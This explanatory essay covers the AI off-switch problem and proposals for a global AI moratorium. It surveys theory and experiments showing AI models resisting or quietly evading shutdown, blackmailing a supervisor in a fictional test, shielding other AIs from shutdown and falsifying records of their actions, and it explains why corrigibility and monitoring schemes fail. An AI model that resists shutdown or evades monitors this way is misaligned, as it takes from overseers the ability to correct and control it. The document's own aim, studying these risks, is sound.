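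The human's margin for error shrinks well before the robot reaches certainty. If the action is good with probability p, and p is at least two thirds, deferring pays only while:

r < 2(1 − p)/(2 − p)

A robot that is 95% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than about 9.5% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure, the limit falls to about 2%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a human always judges correctly, deferring to that human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They don't think a robot should always defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

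They also found that making the robot less sure of itself strengthens its reason to defer, but beyond a certain point makes it less useful, and this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to build confident systems. Using a different model, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also find, in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

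### When uncertainty is not enough

The game assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts this assumption as a third condition on the result. The other two are that the robot is properly uncertain and that the human's decisions are reasonably rational.

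The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, raises a related objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned everything it can from people, asking them gives it no new information. This would be harmless if the AI had learned the right things. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it has no reason to ask whether people want paperclips.

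*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of a similar mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the off-switch game.) An AI has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that reverses the sign of part of its reward function, and it does not know this could happen. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, the error is harmful, and the AI ignores the order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. The human's average loss from this is 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so she would do better not to run the AI.

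Carey then changes the AI so that it must obey a shutdown order, whatever it believes. The human can now expect to gain 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty AI can avoid situations in which she can give the order. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little of the system as possible, ideally one small, verified component. His criticism is the most damaging for practical purposes, because people most need an off switch when they have made a mistake elsewhere in the design.

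Two further objections apply even if the AI has the right goal. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI may not value learning. The proof assumes that the AI maximises average value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An especially cautious AI may avoid information because it could be misleading, and so may an AI that doubts its own reasoning.

Neth also points out that an AI may misunderstand the answer. In his example, an assistant considers booking a hotel that it thinks is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, with probability m, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m. Asking is therefore worse than booking at once if the assistant misunderstands more than about 1.2% of answers.

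Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider an AI that knows things the human does not. A user wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. Only the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
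|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best response is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, since the worst result of running the old code is minor. The user is therefore better off when the AI sometimes bypasses her, even though she is perfectly rational.

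Garber and colleagues prove that an AI may defer to a human less when the human knows more, or when the AI itself knows less. The AI can always defer if it can tell the human everything it has observed, but a frontier model may work through far more material than anyone could read during an emergency.

### Why indifference falls short

Engineers could try to make an AI indifferent to being shut down, instead of making it uncertain. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines ways to do this. The goal was an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and passes the same behaviour on to any new systems it creates. A corrigible AI should also not deceive its programmers and should tend to repair broken safety measures.

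Suppose an AI expects to earn 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone shuts it down. Engineers then add a bonus for being shut down. If the bonus is 8 points, the AI still prefers to avoid shutdown. If it is 15, the AI will try to get itself shut down. If it is exactly 10, the AI is indifferent and has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown.

This balance is fragile, because an AI that could earn an extra 0.1 points by using the button's parts for something else would dismantle the button. In Carey's model, too, a slight benefit from avoiding the button brings back the whole danger. An indifferent AI also has no reason to repair a broken button or to build one into the programs it writes. Soares and his co-authors concluded that none of the proposals they studied met all their requirements, and left the problem "wide-open".

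*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a related method, in which the AI behaves as though nobody will ever shut it down. Such an AI makes no plans to prevent a shutdown, but it would presumably not prepare for one either, for example by making sure a half-finished bank transfer is in a safe state.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems about why it is difficult to design an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. The agent he considers can prevent the button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed, or do neither, and it cares only about what happens afterwards. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent the pressing. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a shutdown, it will reliably cause the pressing. It will leave the button alone only if it has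 no preference between the two, which is rare for an agent with complete preferences. An agent that cares a lot about the future will also give up more to control the button.

An agent with complete preferences is hard to keep indifferent to shutdown, because a slightly better offer breaks an exact tie. If such an agent is indifferent between shutting down today and working for a year to earn $100, it must prefer to keep working when the payment rises to $101. It then has a reason to prevent its shutdown.

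But people often have what philosophers call incomplete preferences. Someone unable to choose between a career in law and one in music will probably still be unable to choose if the law firm adds $100 to the salary. Thornley wants to train agents to have incomplete preferences of this kind between runs of different lengths. The agent would prefer earning more to earning less in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however much it earned in either. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

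Under some further conditions, a POST agent ignores how its actions change the probability of an early shutdown. It would try to do well whether it ran for an hour or a year, but would not give anything up to make the longer run more likely. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences with the uncertainty in the off-switch game.

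Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea in 2026 on small AI agents that collect coins on a grid. The agents could press a button to make the game last longer. With the training reward, they learned to choose randomly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

Thorstad thinks neutrality makes an agent give up too much. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button, which adds three moves and lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a fully neutral one does so only half the time, even if the extra coins are very valuable. He compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who says he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

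The loss matters less when people decide how long a system runs, as they normally do with a hosted model, because they can extend a useful agent's run themselves. It is a bigger problem for a machine that has to keep itself going, such as a warehouse robot that might not recharge its battery. Collecting coins on a grid is also far simpler than what a frontier model does, so we don't yet know whether the training would work at that scale.

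Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems apply to an agent that has been told to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to, because it also cares about the instruction. An AI that respects people's wishes could likewise want to continue until someone tells it to stop. The request is also evidence that something has gone wrong, as in the off-switch game.

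This describes an AI with roughly the right values well, but Carey's faulty AI also received the shutdown request and continued because it was confident in the wrong goal. Thorstad answers that an AI would have to be very badly confused, or largely unconcerned about people, to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and that nobody has shown this to be likely. So the disagreement is mainly about how badly training can go wrong, which the theorems do not address.

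### What Palisade found, and what it means

Palisade Research devised a test in which asking for the next maths problem shuts the model down, and Google DeepMind later adapted it. Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen leading models, and counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and carried on with the problems.

According to Thorstad's account of the published paper, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time when they were not told to allow it. This is not very surprising, since they had a task to finish. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Clearer wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%, and telling it that the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2%.

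Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The most likely explanation is where Palisade put the instruction. Thorstad's figures are for the user's message, and Palisade found that models resisted more when the same instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. This is worrying in itself, because developers would normally put a safety rule there.

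Google DeepMind's researchers, who got full compliance by clarifying the instructions, had further evidence that ambiguity was to blame. When the order to shut down came after the maths was finished, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs each. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted then too. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Gemini failed less often after an advance warning, but 89% of those failures included such reasoning.

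The researchers call this evidence of accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended. They do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. In their version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own. Small differences in wording therefore have large effects, and an operator in an emergency may not have time to find wording that works.

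In the discussion under the Google DeepMind post, a critic argued that it makes little difference whether a goal comes from a prompt or from training, since either can give an AI the reason to avoid shutdown that Omohundro and Bostrom described. One of the researchers replied that the difference matters a great deal, because if people can set an AI's goal in plain language, they can also tell it that obeying a shutdown comes first. He was much more worried about models with long-term goals that nobody gave them.

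Ambiguity does not explain every experiment. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, described a test in which Claude read a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that a supervisor was about to shut Claude down and was having an affair, and Claude often resorted to blackmail. The system card reported a rate of 84% even when the replacement was described as sharing the model's values. Anthropic had deliberately left the model no other way to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. In a later study of models from several companies, Anthropic found that most still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal that conflicted with the fictional company's. It suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the scenario.

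Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Berkeley and Santa Cruz study in which models protected one another. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash had worked well with another AI, it prevented that AI's shutdown in 99.7% of trials. Google DeepMind researchers had found that self-protective scheming almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal, but Dawn Song, a co-leader of the new study, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. Protecting another system differs from resisting one's own shutdown, but it would matter to a company that used AI agents to monitor other agents and shut them down.

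### Can the model tell who is asking?

A model has good reason to doubt some shutdown requests, because an attacker can also type "stop". In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), again including Thornley, let models check whether a request came from the operator by verifying a digital signature. The researchers inserted requests to stop into records of AI agents doing programming work. They tested seven models with six kinds of request, at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

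The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and in 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, which uses command-line tasks. In recorded sessions with real developers the figure was 1.4%. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature, using 300 requests per model on each of the two benchmarks. Finally, they hid false shutdown requests in files and data that the agents read during their work, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

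| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

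When stop orders are unsigned, a model that obeys genuine ones tends to obey false ones too. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when it should, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests, but also nearly a quarter of the real ones. When it could check signatures, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request on this benchmark. Much of the apparent resistance is therefore a security problem that engineers know how to solve, and a developer that relies on written stop orders should sign them.

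The signature did not prevent every failure. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. That is less than 1% of all responses in those sessions, and the figure is somewhat inflated. In nearly a fifth of the failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Other models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Some were warned that they had used 95% of their computing budget and told to stop immediately, but treated the warning as a reason to hurry.

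Most failures on the two benchmarks were also silent, in that the agent issued the next command for its task without refusing or asking for more time. A monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would miss these, so an operator has to check whether the work has stopped.

### From today's models to stronger ones

In Palisade's experiments, the most capable models resisted shutdown the most, while in Biyani and colleagues' 2026 test with signatures, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were among the most obedient. This might mean that developers have trained newer models to accept shutdown, but the tests are too different to establish a trend. Palisade's models could prevent their own shutdown, whereas Biyani and colleagues only asked each model what it would do next and blocked any commands it issued.

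Their method would also miss the most dangerous kind of resistance. An agent would get a perfect score if it persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown, or if it stopped in every test because it recognised the test. The researchers asked two other AI models to judge the transcripts, and the models found the benchmark tests very easy to recognise but the developer sessions much harder to distinguish from real use. The failure rate in the developer sessions fell between those of the two benchmarks, which is mildly reassuring, although differences in tasks and software make the comparison rough.

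Thorstad adds that the Palisade models were only solving maths problems, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether an AI would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. Evidence that models comply is limited in the same way. A model that usually obeys a request to stop fixing software might not obey when more is at stake, and researchers cannot run a realistic test of a catastrophe.

The theory's weakness is that it assumes agents with definite preferences that choose the best action according to them. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current models obviously works this way. The critic on the Google DeepMind post expects models to become more like these agents, because developers increasingly train them to complete long tasks, and a model that lets interruptions stop it will complete fewer of them. That is plausible, but developers can also reward a model for stopping when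 told to. The main unknown is whether a model trained this way would still stop in situations unlike its training.

Better experiments could narrow this uncertainty. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that came from the instructions or the task, and they suggest repeating the test on models deliberately trained to have harmful goals. If those models still stopped for a signed order, that would be evidence against the more pessimistic theories. If they resisted, operators would know that a model that behaves well in ordinary tests might still resist shutdown if its training had gone wrong.

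## What would a global moratorium have to prohibit?

A moratorium would prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, so nobody would have to switch one off. But "stop AI development" is too vague for an inspector to enforce, since even a student fitting a curve to data is in a sense developing AI. Drafts therefore limit things that can be counted, usually the number of operations in a training run. The strictest draft also limits how many chips anyone may own without supervision and restricts the research that scientists may do.

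### What an inspector could count

| Limit on | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs, before they finish | Better algorithms, and gains from letting a finished model reason for longer |
| Cluster size | Anyone with enough chips for a large run | Slow runs on small clusters, and private use of a finished model |
| Capabilities | Dangerous abilities, however cheaply a developer produced them | Abilities that testers fail to find, or find only after training |
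| Research topics | New methods that would make a compute cap useless | Secret work, and ideas from neighbouring fields |
| Chip production | Growth in the world's computing power | Chips already sold |
| Data-centre building | The same growth, at sites too big to hide | Training at sites that already exist |

Proposals most often restrict training compute because a developer knows roughly how many operations a run will need before starting it, so few people would break the rule by accident. Compute is only a proxy for danger, since a company could use 10^25 operations to train a useless model.

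A cap on computation must also define an operation carefully. Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines it as a calculation on 32-bit numbers. Developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading hardly any of their work would count. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, written by people at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, avoids this problem. It counts the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

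MIRI's draft would also put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can together perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. The draft's main cap is 10^24 operations for a training run, which an unmonitored cluster of this size would need two years to reach at full speed, or four at a more realistic half speed. But the draft also sets a lower cap of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model, and the same cluster could reach that in about five months at half speed.

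The cluster limit does little to restrict the use of AI models, because a cluster of exactly 16 H100s is exempt from monitoring and can run a stolen copy of a very large model.

### Five proposals compared

No government backs either treaty draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), the conference paper version of MIRI's draft, explains the reasoning for much the same limits. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty, but thinks individual countries should pause without waiting for one.

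Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored two bills that would apply in the United States first. In March he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. On 23 September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

| Proposal | What it bans | What stays allowed | Who decides | For how long |
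|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Developing, owning or using a system above 10^24 operations, or any human-level AI | Systems below 10^24, with safeguards above 10^21 | Member states, then a new agency | Until the agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24, or above 10^23 on an existing model; some research; unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s | Using existing models; training below 10^22 freely, and up to 10^24 with approval | An International Superintelligence Agency | Until superintelligence is safe to develop, perhaps decades |
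| PauseAI's proposal | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4, unless its safety can be guaranteed | Narrow AI and smaller general models, with approval above a size such as one billion weights | An international AI safety agency | Until developers can build it safely and under democratic control, perhaps forever |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence; for now, work on systems of 10^25 operations or more | Most smaller systems | A new US Department of Artificial Intelligence | The ban is permanent; the pause lasts until the department has staff and rules |
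| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading AI data centres; exporting AI hardware to countries without similar laws | Existing centres, and whatever they train | Congress | Until Congress passes the required laws and expressly ends the ban |

The two treaty drafts share a cap of 10^24 operations but treat existing models differently. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both companies published the weights. Under Miotti's treaty, everyone with a copy would have to delete it, and no government could ensure that they did. MIRI's draft would let people keep their copies but forbid anyone to train a better model.

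Scher and colleagues say that a halt has to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. After that, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require much more intrusive inspections. Their argument makes sense if existing models are safe enough to leave running. But the paper described the models of 2025, and that assumption seems weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

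PauseAI counts a model as "more powerful than GPT-4" if it has more than 10^12 weights, used more than 10^25 operations in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. These tests now give different results. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the compute test would have covered GPT-4. Much smaller models now outperform GPT-4, so the capability test would cover many systems that fall below the other two thresholds. PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancer in medical images.

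The data-centre bill is the furthest from a limit on AI capabilities. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which it leaves undefined. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, even if it has nothing to do with AI. El Capitan, the supercomputer on which an American laboratory simulates nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling, so the bill would apparently prevent the laboratory from upgrading it.

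The bill would not limit what existing centres do. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 20-megawatt site can power about 14,000 H100s. At half speed, they would finish a run of 10^24 operations in under two days. An existing centre of this size could therefore exceed the cap in both treaty drafts every week without violating the bill's moratorium.

Many of the bill's conditions for ending the ban have little to do with dangerous AI. Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, but it would also have to ensure that new data centres create union jobs and do not raise household electricity bills. The bill's export ban applies to countries without comparable laws. Probably no country meets all these conditions, so the export ban would at first cover nearly every country, including American allies.

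### How a fixed cap wears away

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, so a fixed cap becomes more permissive every year. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that factor is k and the cap is C, then after t years a legal run can match what once took:

C × k^t

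With a threefold yearly gain, a cap of 10^24 would be equivalent to 10^24 × 3^3, or 2.7 × 10^25, after three years. With a sixfold gain, the multiplier would be 6^3, or 216. To hold capabilities constant, the drafters would have to divide the cap by the same multiplier.

| Years after the cap starts | What a 10^24 run can match, at 3× a year | The same, at 6× a year | Cap needed to stand still, at 3× | The same, at 6× |
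|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

Under the slower assumption, a developer three years into a moratorium could lawfully train a model slightly better than GPT-4, the limit in the 2023 pause letter. Under the faster one, the developer could match the performance of a training run more than twice as large as the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

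These figures probably overstate the progress that would occur under a cap that everyone obeyed. Researchers test many new methods on large training runs, so capping those runs should also slow the development of methods, though nobody knows by how much. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might get little warning of another advance like it.

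A training cap also does not cover improvements made after training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* mentions new prompting methods, and Scher and colleagues point to models that become more capable by doing more computation before they answer. MIRI's draft restricts research into training methods but expressly excludes methods that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting. A company could therefore keep building better tools around an old model throughout the moratorium.

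Erosion of the compute limit matters much less for a short pause than for MIRI's proposal, which has to last for decades. If the new department under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act took two years to hire staff and write its rules, developers could by then do with 10^25 operations, the Act's limit, what had taken 9 × 10^25 two years earlier. That is a substantial gain, but the department could set new limits when the pause ended.

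### Lowering the cap

Miotti's treaty provides for a conference at least once a year to review the thresholds, which he expects to fall as algorithms improve. Because the treaty also bans possession, lowering a threshold could outlaw models that people already hold legally. Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta published in 2024 and that runs on a laptop, took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train. It would be legal when the treaty began, but a single yearly cut by a factor of three would lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10^23 and make every copy illegal.

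MIRI's draft avoids this, because a lower cap would apply only to new training. But Scher and colleagues note that the smallest cluster inspectors need to watch would shrink as fast as the cap. With a threefold yearly gain, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two, and 0.6 of a chip after three. Inspectors would then be looking for individual chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

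Lowering the cap would also restrict more harmless science. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train, by outside estimates. MIRI's draft would let a laboratory train a similar system without permission. If the 10^22 limit for unrestricted training fell by a factor of three each year, the laboratory would need permission after two years.

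### Restricting research

Drafters who do not want to keep lowering the cap have to slow the progress in algorithms instead. If Anyone Builds It lists five kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for creating frontier models;
- training across scattered or consumer computers;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient designs for those chips.

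A division of the new agency would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work.

The list of prohibitions is very broad. It covers approaches other than machine learning because they might need far less computing power, so a compute cap would not restrain them. Computer scientists have studied such approaches since the 1950s, mostly without causing alarm. Restrictions on efficient chips would also hold back designs whose main benefit is saving electricity.

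Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that these restrictions are unavoidable because AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They expect the restrictions to do negligible damage outside AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so few would face direct restrictions. But the draft would also let the agency monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who work in adjacent areas and of people who used to work on restricted topics, possibly for decades after they changed careers.

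The precedents for secrecy in science are not very reassuring. The draft's commentary cites the American government's attempt in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such a ban was constitutional. PauseAI, which also wants limits on publishing training algorithms, compares such limits to the ban on illegal pornography. That comparison is weak because a training method is an idea that a researcher can describe in a few pages or come up with independently.

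Scher and colleagues answer the objection that these measures would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the current path is worse, because superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is a reason to prefer the treaty to a race, but the monitoring of researchers could still be abused, and they concede that the powers would need narrow limits and transparency.

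The arithmetic supports the drafters' case for restricting research during a long moratorium. If the moratorium capped compute but left research free, it would either become ineffective within a few years or end up covering ordinary computers. Someone who finds the research restrictions unacceptable therefore has good reason to favour a shorter pause.

### Would the ban cover products already on sale?

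Bans based on capabilities do not weaken as algorithms improve, but they are hard to define. The first summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, dated 3 September, covered AI that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as any system that could easily be modified to do so (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The word "match" includes human-level AI, a much lower bar than what most people mean by superintelligence.

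OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at about the human level. If he was right, the sponsors' proposed ban would have covered a model that had already been released. Miotti's treaty has a similar problem, because it prohibits human-level AI regardless of training compute.

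The sponsors' press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, worded the ban differently. It covered systems that "surpass" human intelligence and also systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. OpenAI's o3, which was far from superintelligent, subverted shutdown commands in Palisade's experiments.

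By the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", as quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This is better, but it doesn't specify which humans. Suppose a regulator tests a model in 100 fields, and it beats the average adult in 80 of them and the average professional in 30. The law would ban the model if "human" meant the average adult, but not if it meant the average professional. The bill's alternative test is whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. That threshold is much higher, but no laboratory can safely run the test.

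The bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics". *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the bill bans systems that display these characteristics, which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) says only that the bill's summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters to a company deciding whether its product is legal.

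Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises a serious objection to the bill, which is that AI already in use has the traits it would ban, by the sponsors' own account. The sponsors say in their release that existing models can create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. A model that bluffs at poker deceives humans, and in July some of OpenAI's agents falsified the record of their own actions, which is also hard to describe as anything but deception.

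Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model after repairing it. Repair is plausible when the problem is too much knowledge about viruses, but less plausible when it is deception, because nobody knows how to remove deception reliably.

The penalties make vague wording harder to excuse. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

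MIRI's draft handles the problem more neatly. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and successfully carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could prove in advance that a system met that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build one. An inspector would then need to prove only that a run was too large, and a developer could check whether a run was allowed before starting it. The presumption is unfair to a company with an innocent purpose, but that company could have asked for an exemption. Sanders and Casar could do the same by attaching prison sentences to their limit of 10^25 operations and leaving the regulator to judge capabilities.

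### What the world would give up

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded to the Sanders and Casar proposal the day they announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, said more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The foundation also warned that a ban would give China a strategic advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks".

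Investors would lose money too. Reason (2026) criticises the data-centre moratorium, arguing that almost every American with a retirement account owns shares in companies that AI depends on, such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks of this kind, listing lost AI capabilities, the end of the American lead, possible leaks of secrets to inspectors, and damage to industry and financial markets.

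Supporters reply first that most of today's benefits would continue. Under MIRI's draft, hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models, and the agency could exempt medical technology and self-driving vehicles from the caps. Casar also spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs.

An exemption would need a two-thirds vote of the agency's 15-member council, and the director-general would have to consider the activity safe. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train. A larger successor would need ten votes from a council on which the United States, China and Russia would all have seats.

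Exemptions also work best for specialised systems. If the next medical advances come from a general model that can read the literature, plan experiments and write the software to analyse them, the same skills would also help someone design a weapon. The drafters could not exempt such a model without allowing much of what they want to stop. How much a moratorium would hold back medicine therefore depends largely on whether progress comes from specialised or general models, and nobody can be sure of that yet.

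Supporters also argue that the danger outweighs the lost benefits. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and point out that governments guard against far smaller risks in nuclear power. If, for illustration, faster AI progress would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a ten-year halt would result in 10 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would save that many lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.125 percentage points, even ignoring future generations.

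That threshold looks easy to meet for someone who starts from 10% and thinks a halt would work. Castro's organisation doubts that it would, and a ban that failed to reduce the risk would sacrifice the medicine for no benefit. Some people who take the danger seriously are also wary of a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. But several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

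The sponsors argue that their bill would hold AI companies to promises they have already made. Their release cites Meta's statement that it would "stop development", and OpenAI's that it would "halt further development", if the companies' technology went beyond what they could operate safely. But those promises applied only once a company judged its own system too dangerous, whereas the bill would immediately pause every company above the threshold, including one whose safeguards worked.

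Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, partly agree with their critics about China. They estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause would begin at once. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, Americans would be giving up medical and economic benefits for a delay of months unless other countries stopped too.

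## Could anyone check that a moratorium was being obeyed?

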